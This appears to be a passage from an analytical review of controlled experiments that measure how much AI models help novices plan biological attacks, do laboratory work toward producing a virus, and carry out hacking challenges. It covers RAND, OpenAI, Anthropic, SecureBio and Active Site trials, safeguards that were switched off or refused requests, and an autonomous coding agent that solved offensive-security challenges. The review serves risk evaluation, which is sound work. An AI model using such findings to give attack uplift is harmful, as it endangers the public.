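Making a new variant had also come to require little data and time. Hawkins and colleagues cite requirements of 20 images of the person, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. These figures come from tutorials and the makers' own descriptions, so they are what practised people claim. A beginner would first spend time installing software and fixing errors, and most home computers have less than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Someone who wants to depict a celebrity can use an existing variant, but to depict a classmate they have to make one, find a service that will, or pay somebody.

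The count ends in December 2024, when users uploaded almost 2,400 new variants to the main site. At that pace, the number of variants would have doubled by early 2026, but a change in the site's rules could have stopped the growth at any time. The 15 million figure therefore shows how available these models became over two years, but it is a poor guide to how available they are today.

Downloads prove that a file was public and that many people, or their programs, fetched it. They don't show whether anyone ran the model or how many users it had, since one person may download the same file on three computers while another passes it to 50 friends. Hawkins and colleagues note that these sites can't be used to count the images, because people generate them on their own machines. One download might lead to no images or to 10,000, and only records of cases can connect any of them to a victim.

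The intended use of the variants is also uncertain. On the main site, 14.5% of them were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude". The site banned sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to leave such tags off, and sexual use was not necessarily rare. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the variants would produce.

The downloads don't show how much of a barrier the remaining steps are, but a timed test could. Researchers could give lay participants an ordinary computer and an hour to install a downloadable image model and make a harmless picture of a consenting volunteer. They would record the share who succeeded and the point at which the others gave up.

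## Controlled experiments on knowledge and planning

Covert tests and expert attacks show that people can get harmful answers from AI, but not what they could have achieved with a search engine instead. An uplift experiment adds a group that works without AI for comparison. In experiments on knowledge and planning, participants submit answers or a written plan that nobody carries out, so the results provide evidence about the answer and recognition links.

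### How an uplift experiment works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in a threat model and assign them at random to two groups. One group gets an AI model and the internet, and the control group gets only the internet. Both groups do the same task with the same time limit. Experts then grade the work without knowing which group it came from, and the estimated uplift is

M₁ − M₀

where M₁ is the average score with AI and M₀ the average score without it.

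Random assignment matters because, if participants could choose their group, the more confident computer users might choose AI and do better for that reason alone. A small group can still end up with more able people by luck. Blind grading keeps assessors who expect AI to help from marking its users generously, but it is imperfect because people with AI tend to write longer answers, so a grader may guess who used it.

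The standard error measures how far luck typically moves the estimate:

√(s₁² / n₁ + s₀² / n₀)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores in each group, a measure of their spread, and n is the number of people or teams in it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, which normally requires a difference of about twice the standard error. With few participants the standard error is large, so an experiment can easily miss a substantial uplift, and a high p-value does not show that AI gave no help.

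### RAND's red teams

In an early experiment of this kind, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model from summer 2023. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The suggested team was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone with language model experience, so most of these teams were not novices.

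Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Like HarmScore, a plan's viability score was the geometric mean of two ratings, one biological and one operational. Teams without AI averaged 3.52 and teams with AI averaged 3.30, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). No plan was rated satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, but a study of 12 teams is too small to establish that. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 for the effect on plan scores, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The true effect would have needed to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement. An AI system that raised the average plan score from 3.5 to 4.5 would therefore probably have produced the same result of "no significant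 difference".

Refusals may also explain the null result. One model declined many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Users could more easily get answers from the other, but it was slow and its answers needed checking. One team reported that this second model had provided the information they needed, but their plan scored lowest of the 12. The team's satisfaction was a poor measure of the quality of the help, which is another example of the recognition problem.

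Three extra teams, all with AI, scored very differently depending on their members' backgrounds. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the worst results in the study. These two teams were the closest the study came to testing novices, but no similar team worked without AI, so how much AI helped them is unknown. The third team, made up of experienced language model users, scored 5.24, the highest in the study.

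That high score is weak evidence that jailbreaking skill helps. Only four experts graded the plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, the team also seems to have done well by reading the academic literature carefully. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, inferred that team membership probably mattered more than access to a model. He also criticised the study for not naming the models, which makes it hard to know which later systems the result might apply to.

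RAND has since published a very different view. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) used examples of what newer models could do to argue that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". The two publications can both be right, because models improved in the time between them.

### OpenAI's trial and the dispute over significance

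OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that tested individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and most finished in about three hours. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a single plan.

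Graders who did not know which answers had involved AI scored accuracy on a 10-point scale. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and the average completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

The verdict of "not significant" depended on a statistical correction. Someone who runs 50 tests at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms even if AI has no effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, m:

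α / m

With α = 0.05 and 50 tests (five measures, five tasks and two cohorts), each result would need a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI did not give the number it used, but acknowledged in a footnote that a single uncorrected test of total accuracy would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate because it suits researchers who search through many comparisons without a prior hypothesis, whereas this trial tested one hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He is right about that hypothesis, because a test of total accuracy is the natural way to decide whether GPT-4 helped at all. A correction is reasonable for deciding which particular tasks it helped with. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by naming its main test before it saw the data.

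The correction also made the trial much less sensitive. With 25 people in each group and a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations at the 5% level. At a threshold of 0.001, the effect has to be about 1.2 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. OpenAI pointed out that standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while in a warning system a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

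Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with one of 25 without it. But if GPT-4 had no effect and the same five experts would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also compared the experts' improvement on all five tasks to five coin flips that all come up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison treats the tasks as independent, but the same 50 people did all five, so a slightly more skilled group could have come out ahead on every one.

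The experts in the trial had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students had the ordinary one. A search for refusal phrases found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Because of this difference, the trial can't show that experts gain more from AI than novices do, even though the experts' gain was 0.88 and the students' was 0.25. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended.

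Participants who missed an early step got no accuracy credit for later ones. As Walsh pointed out, someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who found nothing. The scoring rule makes sense for judging whether a plan would work, since a failed step can stop a whole project. But a persistent attacker might find and fix that mistake, so the trial could have missed help that would matter to such a person.

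### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic gave participants more time, up to two days, to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. It ran several of these trials with the model's safeguards removed, so they tested the underlying model rather than the product. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, adds that each group had 8 to 10 participants, supplied by two outside firms. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Outside grading makes the result more credible, since Anthropic had an interest in it.

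Anthropic reported that people using its Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and list it among the reasons Anthropic gave Opus 4 a stricter safety designation.

Groups of nine people can reliably reveal only very large effects. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be about 1.4 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI would outscore roughly 92% of the control group. A clear difference between such small groups therefore suggests a big effect, though its size remains very uncertain. If a future trial of this size finds no difference, that should not reassure developers.

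*Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a later virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for a condition labelled "agentic Mythos Preview". Participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. "Agentic" usually describes a model that carries out many steps without instructions, so the 0.41 increase may overstate what a person would gain from an ordinary chatbot.

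The Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial for the other six companies in July 2025. OpenAI was one of the six and had run a trial with GPT-4, so the list presumably left out older experiments. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) also tries to measure uplift, but in cases of real misuse. These cases have no control group, so investigators have to estimate what the attacker could have done without AI.

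### The study by Scale AI and SecureBio

The study by Zhang and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks than the earlier experiments. It was a collaboration led by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Participants with AI could consult several leading 2025 models, with safeguards on, and compare their answers, as a real misuser could.

The first cohort was ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and sociology, who answered written questions over two months. Each alternated between working with and without AI. This is a within-subjects design, and it largely cancels out differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves. The second cohort was 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program in Python. They did coding and long planning tasks, and each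 worked in only one condition, a between-subjects design.

The ten written-task participants had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up to six hours for the hardest biology problems. The longest task, a virology design exercise in six parts, could take 13 hours. Most of the participants were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. People in the control condition therefore had little reason to cheat by using AI, but all participants probably also had less reason to persist than an attacker would have.

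AI raised scores on seven of the eight task sets. On questions about handling human pathogens, novices averaged 0.104 without AI and 0.413 with it. On one coding task, the scores were 0.167 and 0.778; on another, both groups scored zero. The overall odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If 5% of answers were right without AI, that interval implies that about 12% to 27% would be right with it.

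The written results rest on hundreds of answers, but from only ten people. If AI's benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of τ, then an experiment with k people has a standard error of at least

τ / √k

no matter how many questions each person answers. With ten people and a τ of 10 percentage points, that is about 3 points. This is small compared with the improvement on the pathogen questions, so luck in choosing the ten is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A systematic difference from the public is a bigger worry. Some participants had experience in testing or prompting language models, and people who have never used one might have gained less.

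Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The novices were allowed at least three times as long for a typical question, and the experts might have scored higher with the extra hour. The control group's scores hardly improved with more time, but that is weak evidence about experts, who know better where to look.

On the 13-hour virology task, the control group averaged 0.582 and the group with AI 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI showed no benefit because they had given every participant the published paper the task was based on. If they are right, AI may help novices a good deal in finding the right source, but much less once they have it. But only about 15 people did the task, so the experiment could also have missed a real benefit.

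### What participants wrote about safeguards

The finding that 89.6% of participants gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards calls for more caution than the test scores. It comes from participants' free-text comments, which language models labelled. The suggested questions for these comments were about times when AI was unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, and none were about refusals, so a participant could easily have met a few refusals without mentioning them.

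The unit of analysis is also unclear. The percentage matches 69 out of 77, but only 57 people took part. The 77 may be pairs of a person and a task set, in which case someone who worked on several sets counts more than once.

The "LLM refusal" label raises doubts about the coding itself. The annotating models applied it to 24.7% of cases with AI and 22.1% of cases without AI, although participants in the control condition had no model that could refuse. Unless the label had some other meaning, the annotating models often applied it wrongly.

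The same problem affects the account of why AI helped. Participants most often named explanations and information retrieval as the most useful help, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting major errors mattered more. They estimate that AI increased the share of responses with such a correction by 37 percentage points. In the raw counts, however, only 16.9% of cases with AI are labeled as having one, so the estimate is hard to accept as it stands.

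The test scores are better evidence that safeguards did little to stop participants, since people with AI scored far higher while the safeguards were on. But this evidence applies mainly to questions that a legitimate researcher might ask. Someone who openly asked for help with a weapon would probably have been refused more often.

### When the model does better without the novice

In 2024 OpenAI justified using human participants partly on the grounds that people can improve a model's output by tailoring their questions and correcting its mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, however, the models often did better on their own than when novices used them.

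| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone | Novices' score as a share of the models' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.492 | 51% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 | 70% |
| Human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | 132% |

A simple model helps to interpret the gap. Suppose a model working alone answers a share m of questions correctly. The novice ends up with the right answer to a share f of those questions, and to a share r of the questions the model gets wrong. The novice's score is then

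m × f + (1 − m) × r

For molecular biology, m is 0.492 and the score is 0.253, so f is about 0.51 if r is zero, and lower if novices solved any questions that the model got wrong. Novices therefore missed the right answer about half the time or more on questions that a model could have answered for them.

A novice may miss an answer because they described the question badly, used a weaker model, or rejected correct advice. About half of the cases with AI involved some uncertainty about which of several models to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On these tests, a novice who pasted in the question and copied out the answer might have done better than one who tried to think it through.

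The last row of the table is weak evidence that people add something to the models. It covers 18 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, each answered by one participant. The participants' score of 0.278 is five right answers, and the best model's score corresponds to about four. A few participants also found questions from this set posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers early.

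Deferring to the model is risky outside a test. It works when the model is usually right, but novices have trouble judging when it is. Even participants who claimed complete certainty were right less than half the time with AI, though they did worse without it (about 35% correct).

The gap matters for forecasts of accessibility because it could shrink even if the models don't improve. If novices learn to ask better questions and to trust good answers, they could approach the scores that the models already reach alone. It is uncertain how quickly practice would help. In its trial, OpenAI found no effect of previous experience with language models on accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out.

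Researchers could measure this directly by adding a third group that gets AI and a few hours of training in when to rely on it. If the trained novices scored as well as the models, a developer should treat the models' scores as a better guide to what novices will soon achieve. If they did not, the remaining gap would show how much of the task still depends on what the person knows.

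## Controlled experiments on laboratory and hacking tasks

Someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it. Novices with AI did much better than novices with only the internet on most of the written tasks that Zhang and colleagues set. To test whether AI also helps in practice, researchers have to have novices work in a laboratory or on a practice computer network. These experiments are slow and expensive, so few exist, and AI companies have usually replaced the tested models by the time the results appear.

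### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest laboratory trial is the one Hong and colleagues ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the non-profit Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to the group with AI and 76 to the group with only the internet.

The study had five tasks. Participants first had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last was to measure how much of a genetic molecule a sample contained. The tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used unrelated, low-risk materials for each one so that the results could not be combined to make anything dangerous.

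Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones and work out how to use the equipment. They could try again as often as they liked. Staff taught them only laboratory safety.

The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all with their safety classifiers switched off. The team blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Neither group could email experts or post questions on forums, as a novice outside the trial could, so both may have done worse than they would have with such help. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which someone attempting real misuse would have to find.

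The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants worked under pseudonyms, two couriers collected the samples, and the team mixed samples from both groups before testing. Blind assessment is easier for laboratory results than for written plans, because a cell count reveals less about whether the participant used AI.

### What participants completed

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio (95% interval) |
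|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring the genetic molecule | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

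Several of these counts were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but slightly fewer of its members completed the core sequence, which was the main outcome. None of the differences was statistically significant, and at completion rates this low, a trial of this size could detect only a very large effect.

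The strongest evidence that AI helped is for growing cells (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). Thirteen people with AI and 12 without attended fewer than 35 sessions, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the difference. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for comparing several tasks, so a p-value of 0.025 is only moderately convincing.

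Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis they had not planned in advance. It combined results from all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. The model estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true multiple lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

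The same model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model treats the tasks as related, so better results on the other tasks raise it. This is a sensible way to use limited data, but it assumes that AI helps to a similar degree across the tasks, and the DNA assembly results cast some doubt on that.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair for these models and users if "large" means a tripling. A doubling remains possible, and a regulator would care a good deal if the number of people able to make a virus doubled.

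Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, such as requesting materials or getting a first usable result. At 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group with AI. The steps are not independent tests, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four. A group with more people willing to start would therefore also be ahead at many of the later steps. In a model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that AI gave some help with progress.

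In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict what share of the participants would complete the core tasks. The median forecasts were 12% with only the internet and 27% with AI. The forecasters were too optimistic about novices in general and far too optimistic about how much AI would help them.

### How participants used the models

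People in the group with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though their total use varied widely. Heavier users did not clearly do better at growing cells. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each additional standard deviation of use, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial can't rule out either a considerable advantage or a disadvantage for heavy users.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People with AI access could split their votes among several models, so this ranking understates how useful they found AI overall. Still, video plausibly teaches some manual techniques better than text does.

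Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group's loss of confidence was probably a reaction to the models and not just to difficult work.

General ability may have mattered more than a little prior training. Each standard deviation increase in score on a non-verbal reasoning test nearly doubled the odds of growing cells successfully, while prior biology experience made almost no difference. Nobody in the trial had much experience, so the comparison is weak evidence about people with real training. But it suggests that a threat model should not treat all novices as equally likely to fail.

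### Wrong advice and failed handwork

The original records suggested that most participants with AI failed at the lab work of assembling DNA. Sixty of the 77 requested materials, and by Hong and colleagues' count 56 of those 60 requested the right ones, but only 12 participants finished.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that compared these records with the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four used an unsuitable method to join the right pieces.

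| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group with AI | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Finished the task | 12 | 41% |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people with the right materials succeeded, or 21%. On the new count, 12 of 29 did, or 41%. Thirty-one people failed because they chose the wrong pieces or the wrong method, 17 had a workable combination but did not finish, and 17 never requested anything.

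Choosing the pieces and the method requires no manual skill, since participants had the DNA sequences and could do it on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected AI to be particularly useful here, but the participants' conversations showed that the models of mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author at Active Site, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

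If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable combination and 41% of them had succeeded, roughly 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is 32% of the group with AI, compared with 18% of the internet group. But people who followed bad advice may also have been less careful in the lab, in which case fewer than 25 would have succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues also treat the 41% as an upper estimate.

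The table covers only people with AI. A matching count for the internet group would show whether the models caused mistakes or merely failed to prevent ones that beginners make anyway. The internet group's slightly higher completion rate fits either explanation.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. More uplift seems likely for the desk work, where researchers can give the old questions to a new model and check its answers. It is less certain for the 17 people who had a workable combination and still did not finish. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues were more cautious. After learning the trial's results, they predicted that 7% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

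### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The reanalysis is relevant to a longer dispute about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects the public. One side argues that a novice with perfect written instructions would still fail because so much laboratory skill comes from experience. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. According to the article, a textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it.

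Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long each kind takes to learn.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
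| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document describes | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. They say many people can learn these skills because teaching materials are plentiful and many procedures work despite mistakes. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems.

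Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of these people had teachers, colleagues and years of courses. The Active Site trial is a better test for someone working alone. Its results on basic skills support Jia and colleagues, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks with no AI and no instruction in the technique. Hong and colleagues had expected tacit knowledge to make this difficult. The results on harder tasks support Hong and colleagues, since only nine of the 76 produced the virus.

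AI helped most clearly with growing cells, while the group with AI did slightly worse at assembling DNA. This pattern also conflicts with a simple version of the tacit-knowledge argument, which holds that AI can supply facts but not practical skill and so predicts that it would help most with desk work and least with handling cells. A likely reason is that growing cells is a well-documented procedure, so the models could give sound step-by-step instructions. Assembling the DNA required them to analyse sequences, which they often did incorrectly. The models' accuracy therefore mattered at least as much as whether a task was done by hand.

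Jia and colleagues also cite an existing division of tacit knowledge into three types, which helps explain this. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down but usually isn't, or is hard to find. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory, and "communal" knowledge exists only across a team. A model trained on a vast amount of text may be good at supplying weak tacit knowledge, because someone has often described the trick somewhere. It has no comparable way to train a person's hands, although videos and practice can help.

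Experts may misjudge how hard the work is for beginners. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, 17 virologists gave a median forecast of 30% for the internet group, while practised forecasters without that expertise predicted 8%. The true figure was 6.6%. The samples were too small to be sure that the forecasters are more accurate, but people who have done a procedure for years may forget what a beginner finds difficult. This could also apply to the scientists at SecureBio.

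Both sides agree that some laboratory judgement takes years to acquire, but they mainly disagree about whether causing serious harm requires such judgement. The trial can't settle this because its tasks were separate and harmless, and the DNA assembly task was simpler than it would be in a real project. An experiment realistic enough to settle the question would be too dangerous to run.

### Smaller studies with novices

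*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. An experiment this small can prove little, but the researchers could still learn a lot by watching the participants.

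On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, at least three of them would be in the AI group by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without. Tests then confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

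The researchers also helped anyone who was stuck. This kept people working long enough to reveal later problems, but it makes the completion rates a poor guide to what a novice could do alone. It may also have narrowed the gap between the groups, since people without AI had more to gain from an expert's hint.

The observations were more informative than the totals. An earlier version of the experiment used a model that could see and speak, but people found it distracting and mostly relied on its text. Its instructions also frequently included pressing a red button on machines that had none. Answers from o1 seemed to be free of this mistake, but they were so long that reading them slowed people down. A developer could conclude that advice about particular equipment is a weak point, and Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that refusing to give it could hinder misuse.

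Their data also show that the second day was a difficult stage, since five of the six people who failed on the first attempt failed then. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies let people try every stage even if they fail an earlier one. The Active Site trial did this only in part, because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. Many never reached that task, so the trial could not test whether AI would have helped them with it.

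Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should aim for rich description instead of statistical significance. They are right that ten people can provide useful observations, and that a yes-or-no result leaves out a lot. But a regulator can't learn from description how often novices would succeed, and stories of people being helped or misled are easy to find in any group. The strongest design would combine close observation with a large randomised trial.

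The UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a language model. It did not say how many people took part, how many succeeded, or how a group without AI performed. The model may therefore have helped a lot or not at all, since some novices in the Active Site trial succeeded with only the internet.

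The institute also found that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. That could mean the model helped, but persistent people would probably ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found a weak relationship between use and success, which only slightly supports either reading.

The institute found that non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. When it tested the models alone, it found a weakness like the one in the reanalysis. Models designing a piece of DNA from start to finish on a computer could find the right sequences but sometimes failed to put them in the right order. Both results can be true because a plausible procedure may still depend on one decision that the model gets wrong.

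### RAND's hacking trial and the agents that followed

Hacking experiments have a practical advantage over laboratory experiments because people can complete a whole attack on a practice network without endangering anyone. Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants from different skill tiers faced three chains of challenges, each leading from a first foothold to a completed attack. Those with AI could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

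Most of the effects on completing whole attacks were not statistically significant, and the gains on the easiest chain (18 percentage points for novices, five for technical participants) are very uncertain. Splitting 157 people by AI access and into just two skill tiers leaves fewer than 40 per group on average. If about half of each group completed the chain, the margin of error for each gain would be about 22 points either way. The larger gain among novices is therefore worth investigating but isn't evidence that AI helps them more.

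The estimate that AI made novices 2.2 times as fast also needs care, because it counts only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, they probably took longer than the others and lowered the average speed of the group with AI. AI could then have made people who would have finished anyway more than 2.2 times as fast.

Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, so the trial tested something closer to a public product than the Active Site trial did. Refusals slowed people down, but the summary figures don't show how many gave up because of them. Without safeguards, AI might have helped more.

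Meta had reported a similar overall result in 2024 for its open-weight model Llama 3. Volunteers with access to the model did not do significantly better at hacking challenges than they did with the internet alone. In both trials the model gave advice, and people had to carry out the attack themselves.

Four weeks after RAND published its trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges with most of the human work removed. The researchers gave them to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can run commands on a computer by itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. Participants in the RAND trial had eight hours, and most failed at the harder challenges even with AI.

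The researchers used plain requests that required no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck. This makes the result highly relevant to novices, although none took part. A novice would have to install the program, which some non-technical people would find daunting, and notice when it had stopped working. Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with the installation.

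The models were newer than those in the human trial, and the program could now act on its own, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so some of the recorded times and costs may be lower than they would be for a fresh attack.

The practice systems had no defenders trying to detect and stop an intruder. AI models might also refuse requests to attack a real company more often than requests to solve a practice challenge. Sperisen and colleagues still think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will soon be able to break into many systems whose owners have not fixed known flaws, if they can't already. For such systems, the human trial measured what people could do with a 2025 chatbot, so it would be a mistake to treat it as reassurance about current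 products.

### More help in starting than in finishing

In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the opening questions. The laboratory trial shows a similar pattern when we compare how many people reached an intermediate milestone with how many finished. The table leaves out virus production because its milestone and final result used different measurements and some people passed the final test without reaching the milestone.

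| Task | Group | Reached the milestone | Finished | Share who went on to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | Internet only | 49 | 42 | 86% |
| | With AI | 58 | 53 | 91% |
| Assembling DNA | Internet only | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| | With AI | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Measuring the genetic molecule | Internet only | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| | With AI | 14 | 8 | 57% |

In all three tasks, more people reached the milestone with AI than without it. In the two harder tasks, a smaller share of those who reached the milestone with AI then finished. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of this, but there are also good reasons to expect it.

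AI may bring less able people to a stage they would not have reached alone. Suppose that 20 people reach the last stage without AI and 15 of them finish. With AI, another 20 people reach it, but only five of these finish. The share of people at the last stage who finish falls from 75% to 50%, even though nobody does worse and the total who finish rises from 15 to 20. This could explain the result for measuring the genetic molecule, where the total rose. It can't fully explain the result for assembling DNA, where fewer people finished in total.

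Wrong advice can also take a long time to detect. A participant who chose the wrong pieces of DNA could continue with the assembly until a test failed, and would then have less time to start again. Mistakes in early steps, such as finding a procedure or requesting materials, rarely have such delayed consequences.

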